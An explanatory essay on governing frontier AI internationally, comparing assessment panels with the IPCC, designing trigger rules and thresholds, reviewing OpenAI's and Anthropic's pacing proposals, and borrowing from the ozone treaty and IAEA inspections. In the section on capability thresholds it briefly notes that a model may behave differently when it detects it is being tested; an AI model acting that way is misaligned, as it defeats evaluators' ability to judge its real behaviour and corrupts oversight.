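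The OECD supplies methods as well as assessments. Its expert group on AI futures includes people from governments, universities and companies. In November 2024 the group published lists of ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The OECD has also written scenarios of AI progress up to 2030, and in 2025 it introduced a five-level scale for each of nine abilities, such as language and problem solving. These give governments common terms for describing progress. The OECD publishes this work on no fixed schedule, and its scenarios describe possibilities without predicting which will happen.

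The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years as individuals, and no more than two may come from one country. Bengio chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, so the two assessments are not fully independent of each other.

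The panel's main product is a yearly summary of existing research, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel's mandate doesn't require forecasts. Its first publication, the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July. According to the UN's announcement (2026), the panel described trends in AI and warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with growing capabilities. The panel has since begun publishing short briefs on particular subjects, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

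The panel has to present its findings at every Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all member states. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, where one of the session chairs said that the panel provides the evidence and the Dialogue provides the direction. The second will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Its chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to lead talks between governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027. The panel's findings can reach governments this way, but governments don't have to act on them.

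### How the climate panel reaches agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for such a body. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and 195 governments are now members. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own.

Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and elected scientists on the IPCC's bureau select authors from among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, gender and experience. For the current assessment, the bureau chose 664 people from 3,771 nominees. They are unpaid. Experts review a first draft, then experts and governments review a second, and authors have to respond to every comment. The 2021 volume on climate science had 234 authors and received more than 78,000 comments.

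IPCC reports use scenarios to separate human choices from scientific uncertainty. Researchers first describe how population, economies and energy use might develop, then calculate the resulting emissions and run climate models on them. In the 2021 report, warming by the end of the century was about 1.4°C in a scenario with very low emissions and about 4.4°C in one with very high emissions. The IPCC gives a range for the warming in each scenario but no probability for the scenario itself, since that depends on what governments do. An AI panel could similarly ask what would follow if computing power grew quickly or slowly. Its answers would be much less reliable, because no tested theory connects computing power to dangerous abilities the way physics connects emissions to warming.

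IPCC authors also give ordinary words fixed meanings.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

On this scale, the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance would be "about as likely as not". A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Authors can therefore say that something is likely but the evidence is thin, which would have helped readers of METR's 80% guess. Fixed terms also show how a judgement changes. The IPCC considered it "likely" in 2001 that humans had caused most recent warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. But readers don't always learn the scale. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu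 and colleagues found that people took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the authors intended, so a panel should print the numbers beside the words.

Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus. The scientists are present and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments can't rewrite the chapters, but they can shorten the summary. In Berlin in 2014, they removed figures showing emissions by country income group, which some governments feared would weaken their position in climate negotiations. In March 2023, the meeting to approve the final summary of the last assessment ran two days late, and some delegates from poorer countries had to leave before it ended.

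### Legitimacy and speed

Line-by-line approval makes the findings hard for governments to disown. A delegation that accepted a sentence about the causes of warming can't easily call it foreign propaganda at the next negotiation. The same commitment would be valuable for AI because governments disagree about how dangerous frontier models are and may suspect a rival's scientists of exaggerating. Broad participation matters for the same reason. At the Global Dialogue, a session chair from Costa Rica cited the panel's finding that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main discussions on AI governance. Chinese companies and institutes contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which calls for a central role for the UN.

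The IPCC's process is slow. It has completed its assessments five to nine years apart, and even its special report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments requested in December 2015, took until October 2018. Long cycles work for climate science because the main findings of one assessment are usually still valid at the next. AI may change much faster. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they grow by a factor of about 3 in one year, about 35 in three years and about 4,000 in seven. At that rate, most of an AI assessment on a seven-year cycle would be out of date before the next one was published.

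Consensus can also hide the most serious possibilities. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The figures left out faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists couldn't yet agree on how to estimate it. The IPCC stated this openly, but many readers remembered only the numbers. The upper end of the range in its next assessment was nearly a metre. A panel on AI could make the same mistake with a rapid acceleration in AI progress, the subject on which experts disagree most. It should publish the spread of its members' estimates, including the extremes, as well as the findings they can all accept.

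Existing AI assessments are mostly designed for speed. Governments don't approve the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's reports line by line, so both can be published every year, with short updates. But a government can then more easily ignore a finding it dislikes. To combine speed with government approval, governments could approve only the parts that change slowly, such as definitions, the probability scale and the list of questions, perhaps every three years. Scientists would then update the answers every few months without further approval. A government could still dispute an estimate, but it would already have agreed to the question and the method for answering it.

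## Turning warnings into agreed action

When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, the staff on call had no clear rule about who should stop the test. Governments could likewise all accept a test result and have no clear rule about who should act on it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to track risk from the ability to hold back development, and a country that is good at the first can still be bad at the second.

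Governments can more easily agree on a fair rule for responding to warnings before one arrives, because they are less sure whom the rule will hurt. Once a warning arrives, they will know whose model prompted it. The country whose company built the model will have reasons to doubt the evidence, and its rivals will have reasons to exaggerate it. Agreeing early helps less with AI than with many other risks, because everyone knows that the model will probably be American or Chinese.

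### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is a rule that ties a particular finding to a particular response. If several countries want a trigger for models that can break into well-defended computer networks, they have to agree on five things.

1. The indicator is what they measure, such as how many of 50 realistic practice networks a model can break into without human help.
2. The threshold is the level that counts, say 20 of the 50.
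3. Somebody has to decide that a model has crossed the threshold. A developer that judges its own model has a reason to find that it broke into only 19, while a vote of governments could take months. Two or three testing institutes could decide faster than governments and more independently than the developer.
4. The response might be that the developer offers the model only to approved security firms while software makers repair the flaws it can find.
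5. The restriction also needs an end. It could stop on a fixed date, after a successful test of the safeguards, or by a new decision. A date is predictable, but the restriction may then lapse while the danger is unchanged. Without any agreed end, developers will fight harder against the start.

The Call for Control published by the President of the Republic of Finland covers only two of these five parts, the kind of indicator (capability) and the first response (a meeting of states). The leaders left open the level, who decides, and what happens after the meeting. The United States and China have a similar gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline between the two countries. A hotline can carry a warning within minutes, but neither government would know what the other had to do next.

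### Computing power, tested ability and perplexity

The simplest indicator is the amount of computing power a developer uses to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its most strictly regulated class above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that a developer can estimate the computing power before training starts, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A small company far below the threshold also knows that the stricter rules do not apply to it.

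Computing power is only a proxy for danger, so over time a fixed threshold can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figures, which would put it above the European threshold although its abilities are now ordinary. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If they need only a third as much each year, and a model took 10²⁶ operations in 2024, an equally capable one would take about 10²⁵ in 2026 and fall below the Californian threshold.

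A capability threshold is closer to the risk than a computing threshold, because it concerns what a model can do rather than how its developer made it. But the result depends on the test, the skill of the testers and whether the model behaves normally when it detects signs of a test. The result also comes late, since the model already exists, and somebody could steal it, by the time an institute finds that it can help make a biological weapon. Governments can combine the two thresholds by using the computing threshold to notify developers before training that they will have to run tests, and then basing the response on the test results.

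OpenAI has proposed a third indicator. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a score of 4 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

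Perplexity reflects gains in efficiency that a count of operations misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR who considers it much better than computing power alone for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure for slowing AI. Developers can also measure it during training, before anyone uses the model, but they would all have to use the same secret text and correct for the different ways their models divide text into pieces. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, and later training and tools can make one model a much better hacker than another with the same score, so governments would still need tests of specific dangers.

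### What one warning is worth

Even a good test makes mistakes, so a government has to decide how likely a danger must be before it acts. Let *p* now stand for the probability that a model is dangerous, *C* for the cost of acting when the model is safe, and *L* for the loss from doing nothing when it is dangerous. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *L*. Acting is the better choice when

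*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

This assumes that acting in time prevents the whole loss, and it ignores what the action costs when the model really is dangerous.

Suppose 5% of new frontier models are dangerous in some agreed sense, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. So only 45 of the 140 flagged models, about 32%, are dangerous.

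State A puts *C* at 5 and *L* at 50, perhaps because it has no frontier developer and many poorly protected hospitals. It should act when the probability exceeds 5/55, or about 9%. State B has a leading developer and thinks the danger is less serious, so it puts both *C* and *L* at 20 and should wait until the probability reaches 50%. The table shows what each state would do as evidence accumulates, assuming a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent.

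| Evidence | Probability of danger | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, no warning | 0.6% | Waits | Waits |
| One test, with a warning | 32% | Acts | Waits |
| A warning, then a clean second test | 5% | Waits | Waits |
| Two warnings | 81% | Acts | Acts |

After one warning, the two states agree on every fact about the model but do opposite things, and neither is being irrational. If they wait until then to discuss what each stands to lose, State A will probably accuse State B of ignoring the science, and State B will accuse State A of panicking.

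The two states could agree beforehand that one warning leads to a second test by a different institute within two weeks, and that two warnings lead to a pause. Both would be content with that rule once the second result is in. State A would have to accept two weeks of risk, so it might ask for restricted access to the model in the meantime. The second test has to differ substantially from the first, because if both institutes use the same flawed questions, the second warning adds almost nothing.

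A milder first response can also help. If State B could choose a short pause that costs it 5 and prevents the whole loss of 20, it should act when the risk is above 20%, so one warning would be enough. If the pause prevented only half the loss, the threshold would rise to 33%, and State B would narrowly refuse.

States can also reach agreement through payment. After one warning, a full response is worth about 12.7 to State A and costs State B about 7.1, if both states measure value in the same units. State A could pay State B 10 to act, and both would be better off.

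The two states also need similar beliefs about how common dangerous models are. If only 1% of new models were dangerous, a model that triggered one warning would have about an 8% chance of being dangerous, and even State A should not act. A shared scientific assessment is useful partly because it can narrow disagreement about this rate before a warning arrives.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people. Their first principle is that AI developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that these limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Their second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before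 passing each capability threshold.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and they point out that OpenAI's own pause in September had "a real competitive cost". But they don't set the first limit or propose who should check compliance or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. Of the five parts of a trigger, OpenAI has offered an indicator and outlined a response and an end.

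Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if developers decide for themselves when to loosen the limits. But a limit that an outside body can revise is still a limit, and a permanent one would soon be wrong. OpenAI has also called for mandatory American rules based on capability and for shared international standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

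A more basic objection concerns any rule that stops a developer only when it fails to show that a model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Westover's other objections are more specific to AI:

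- Thieves can steal a company's methods and build the dangerous model themselves, even if the company stops in time.
- Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model with dangerous abilities is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement under heavy commercial pressure, and might approve dangerous models.
- Loose judgement also lets a regulator favour one company over another.
- Other countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. A company that slows down now shows that it is serious.

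Governments can partly answer the first objection by setting the threshold well before the cliff, which the decision rule supports whenever *L* is much larger than *C*. The weakness of current safety arguments is harder to address. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that disputed judgements are unavoidable, but still wants governments to be able to block models because the alternative is to trust the companies. Unlike a fixed delay, a rule of this kind also lets a developer with good safeguards continue as soon as it has shown them.

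### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a rule that needs less judgement. After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei's November essay includes this "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement in an outline of American legislation, along with risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside companies. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), had already called for slower improvement in AI capabilities.

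The wait applies to every major new model, whether or not anyone has found a danger, and ends after a set period. It doesn't require proof that a model is safe or dangerous, though someone still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. It also gives evaluators time to study each model before it affects the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop, but changed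 the 50 to 85 after reading the new essay.

Two estimates suggest that even the longer wait would have a modest effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delay is still longer than the wait because slower research also postpones each later model. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay had an effect of only two or three days, though that is probably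 a slight underestimate. All these figures come from versions of one group's model, so their agreement is weak evidence.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay stayed at 2.1 times the wait, as in Gould and Bostock's 60-day case, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The ratio was higher for the 14-day wait, so it may fall as waits get longer, in which case a one-year delay would require a wait of more than 174 days. Westover suggests six months as a stopgap.

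Amodei replies that the company may lengthen its own wait, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Lifland also sees a 14-day wait as useful practice. A company that has never kept its best model away from its own researchers will discover problems that are better solved before a crisis.

Responding to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a general slowdown might have protected its lead. The November outline partly meets this objection because a public agency would set the length of the wait and the government could block models, but Anthropic's own 14-day wait remains voluntary.

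### Limits on research, and the question of China

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares speed limits such as Amodei's, safety gates such as OpenAI's, and limits on inputs, mainly computing power. Leicht recommends using all three in sequence. Limits on inputs are easy to measure and agree to, but companies can get around them fairly easily. Leicht also thinks governments will probably try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has designed a good method. Without one, they may shut down a laboratory or ban new models.

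In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a limit on inputs. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and no company could use more than 15% for research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable. In one of their illustrations, the share for this research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, so a company would give up some progress but have more computing power to sell. Like the waiting period, the cap would work only if auditors could find computing power that a company hides.

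The main political objection to all these proposals is that China would catch up. If the American lead is six months and a 60-day wait shortens it by 126 days, only about two months would remain. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

Two papers respond to the concern that an American slowdown would let China catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that a slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which a few months' delay wouldn't remove. It also considers several ways this could fail, including that China might pool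 its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, or that American controls on chip exports might break down.

These replies support a delay of months better than a delay of years. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The two countries would then need a trigger that both accept and a way to change it as AI changes. OpenAI's limits could loosen and Amodei's agency could lengthen its wait, but an agency can revise only its own country's rule.

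### How the ozone treaty changes its own rules

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has the best-known procedure for revising shared rules quickly. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, before researchers had confirmed what caused the hole, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol, agreeing to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

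That first target was too weak, but the countries had also agreed on how to change it:

1. At least every four years, the parties assess whether their controls are adequate. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs.
2. If a party proposes a change to the schedule, the treaty's secretariat sends it to all the others at least six months before they meet.
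3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The change, called an adjustment, normally takes effect six months after formal notice. It binds every party, even one that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

The parties used this procedure almost at once. In 1990 they decided to end CFC production and consumption by 2000, with later dates for developing countries. In 1992, five years after promising only to cut CFCs by half, they brought the deadline for this near-total ban forward to 1996 for richer countries.

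Adjustments work only for substances the treaty already covers. To add a new one, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

National law also has to change when a treaty does. The US Clean Air Act requires the government to speed up its own schedule if the protocol's becomes stricter. But in 2006 a US appeals court held that another kind of decision by the parties, which granted exemptions for a pesticide, was not law that American courts could enforce. Each country in an AI treaty would need a provision like the Clean Air Act's, or a new threshold would bind governments but not developers.

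### Which of ozone's advantages AI has

AI shares one important condition with CFCs, a small number of producers. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. Belfield expected rules for frontier AI to concern only five to ten of the largest companies. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the international control list for nuclear equipment. However, anyone can copy an open-weight model, which refrigerator makers could not do with DuPont's factory.

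A bigger difference is the availability of substitutes. People who bought refrigerators and spray cans did not care which gas was inside, so once DuPont and its competitors could sell other gases, a ban on CFCs became a business opportunity. With frontier AI, the ability that customers and armies want is often also what makes a model dangerous. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help both defenders and attackers. Existing models with good safeguards are a partial substitute, and the cap that Larsen and Dean propose would push companies to sell more of them. A bank may be satisfied with these models, but a government that fears a rival's more capable model probably would not be.

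The parties to the ozone treaty also had less to gain from cheating than parties to an AI agreement would, because extra CFCs gave no country a military advantage. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and richer countries paid much of what it cost poorer ones to switch to substitutes, as State A could pay State B. An AI agreement could offer countries chips, access to models or help with testing in return for joining. These would appeal more to countries that lack them than to the United States or China.

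Ozone negotiators had a common unit as well. Scientists could estimate how much ozone a tonne of each gas destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, so the parties could count different gases together under one limit. Computing power and perplexity don't measure the danger of AI in this way.

A four-year cycle is too slow for AI, as is the climate panel's longer one. An AI treaty could have its experts report every six months and let the parties vote soon afterwards to adjust thresholds. It could sensibly require ratification only for a new kind of obligation, as the ozone treaty does for a new gas. Adjustments could require a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of the others, so that neither group could impose a threshold on the other. With only two or three countries in the first group, though, the United States or China might be able to block any change.

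The treaty therefore has to provide for deadlock. When the parties to the Montreal Protocol disagree about a faster schedule, the old one continues to reduce the permitted amounts. A fixed computing threshold would get weaker each year as developers became more efficient. Negotiators could counter this by having the threshold fall by, say, two-thirds each year unless the parties vote to change it. A country could then not loosen the rules simply by blocking a vote.

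## Verifying compliance and running the arrangement

A threshold that tightens automatically has no effect unless someone notices when a developer exceeds it. Restraint depends on the chance of being caught and on the consequences, so countries would need inspectors who can find breaches and an institution that responds to them.

### What inspectors could check

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will allow a very large training run without telling the other and testing the model. Inspectors could look for breaches in five places. Rival states have hardly tried any of these checks on each other's AI, so the confidence levels are rough.

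| What to check | Who could check it | Confidence today |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Foreign governments by satellite, inspectors on site | High for the existence and rough size of the largest sites |
| Chips | National auditors, later an international agency | Moderate for registered chips, low for smuggled ones |
| Training records | Inspectors with secure computers | Low |
| Evaluation results | Government testing institutes | Fairly high for what a tested model can do, low for how it behaves outside tests |
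| Safety procedures | Independent auditors, helped by whistleblowers | Moderate for written rules, low for daily practice |

The largest data centres are hard to hide. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the biggest training run feasible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines of such a site, but not what its chips are computing. A developer could also split a run among smaller sites, and Belfield acknowledges that advances in such distributed training would weaken the case for controls based on computing power.

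Belfield therefore suggests that the largest data centres send auditors anonymised usage reports. Auditors could check these by sending randomly chosen chips a cryptographic challenge, a calculation that a chip can finish on time only if it is idle. A late answer may mean the chip is doing unreported work, but it doesn't reveal what that work is. Most chips in a commercial data centre are busy with legitimate tasks, so auditors would also need a way to tell training from ordinary customer use.

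Yonadav Shavit, whose 2023 paper Belfield draws on, also proposed a check on training records. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the training data used between them. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the developer has falsified 5% of the intervals, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. In a run with 1,000 intervals, repeating 59 would take about 6% of the original computation.

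Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so inspectors have to allow small differences, and a developer might hide something within them. Inspectors also need the developer's data and methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Even accurate records of one run don't rule out another that the developer never recorded.

Institutes have much more practice with evaluations. The American institute CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A foreign institute would also need proof that it had tested the model the company actually uses. The company could provide a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file containing the model's weights. Any change to the file changes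 the code, so inspectors could compute it again later in the data centre and check that it matches. A match would not reveal whether a more dangerous model was stored somewhere else.

Auditors can check a company's safety procedures by reading its rules, questioning staff and tracing what happened in past incidents. METR and Redwood Research did some of this at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI chose the week they could study. Inspectors under a treaty would need the right to choose what they study.

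Researchers disagree about how much verification is possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several describe AI as inherently hard to verify because software is opaque, changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses. In one of the 43, Mauricio Baker argues that negotiators could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has handled successfully, but they would have to concentrate on chips and develop the technical methods and institutions in advance.

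### How the International Atomic Energy Agency checks states

Many proposals for AI verification borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check all their nuclear material. The process has four steps.

1. Each state declares its nuclear facilities, explains their design and reports how much nuclear material they hold.
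2. Operators measure what enters and leaves each facility, and the agency checks whether the accounts balance.
3. Inspectors visit to count and weigh items, take samples, and install seals and cameras.
4. If inspectors find a breach, the agency's 35-state Board of Governors can demand a correction and report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The accounting uses a simple formula:

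material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg, ships 55 kg and ends with 103 kg. Then 2 kg is unaccounted for. If the measurements have a standard error of 1 kg, inspectors have reason to investigate, though the gap is far below the 8 kg that the agency treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month.

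Accounting alone works less well at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the annual uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten times the amount needed for a bomb. This is one reason the agency also uses seals, cameras and frequent inspections.

Even successful detection may not lead to effective action. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. North Korea then refused to let inspectors see two suspicious sites, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. The council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions at the time. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

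An AI agency that relied on the Security Council would have even more difficulty, because the United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves. It would need penalties that don't depend on the council, such as an automatic loss of access to chips, models or markets.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked what states had declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, where the declared material was in order.

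After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council demanded in April 1991 that it give up its weapons programmes, and gave inspectors far wider access. In June a team tried to stop a truck convoy leaving a military site near Fallujah. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the cargo, which included parts of calutrons, machines that use large magnets to enrich uranium. Iraq had run a secret weapons programme with thousands of staff, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

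The agency's members responded in stages. In 1992 the board confirmed that inspectors could demand special inspections at undeclared places. The agency began wiping surfaces to collect tiny particles that can reveal past enrichment, and making more use of satellite images and information from governments. In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which states also declare uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. It also lets inspectors visit more locations with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting.

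More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. Iran applied one provisionally without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021.

An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. Inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice, and access to records of chip sales and electricity use to help them decide where to look. A data centre gives off heat while it runs, but inspectors who arrived a year later would have no close equivalent of the particle samples to show what model someone had trained there.

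### What carries over to AI

A fixed quantity of plutonium is a stable basis for inspections. A comparable quantity for AI is the number of chips needed for a forbidden training run. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

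Suppose a country has declared a million of these chips and secretly removes 32,000, or 3.2%. An inspector who looks for 93 chips chosen at random from the register has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But if the computing power needed for the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, about 3,600 chips would be enough to achieve it two years later, and the inspector would have to look for more than 800 to have the same chance of detecting their removal. That is still quite feasible, but the allowed margin for missing chips has to keep shrinking, whereas the 8 kg margin for plutonium stays the same.

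The calculation also assumes a complete register. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each is a separate object, but companies have already sold millions without registering them. Belfield proposes starting with a unique identifier for each advanced chip, then tracking changes of ownership and adding random audits.

A bigger difference is that a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the material accounting that would show 8 kg of plutonium missing would not reveal the theft. Hatz notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel, according to a leading study of controls on computing power, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Controls on hardware can therefore limit who trains the next model, but do much less about models that already exist.

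The leading role of private firms in AI need not prevent international inspection. Private companies run many nuclear plants too, and the IAEA makes its agreements with states, which then require their companies to admit inspectors. The American government lacks the legal power to require this of AI companies. According to Tanner and colleagues, a presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The United States would have to pass a law before it could promise foreign inspectors entry to a company's data centre.

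The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept only limited, voluntary inspections. An AI agency built the same way would thoroughly inspect countries such as Norway and Kenya but leave out those with the most capable models.

A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, and inspectors from Moscow watched a plant in Utah. They could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile without touring the whole factory. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could similarly count chips, but chips used for permitted and forbidden runs look the same. One study in the review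 concludes from the treaty that technical ways to distinguish permitted from restricted AI systems would be crucial.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one of the reviewed studies, the Non-Proliferation Treaty later succeeded because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China may not yet share such an interest in AI, and no event like Hiroshima has made the danger of AI plain to everyone.

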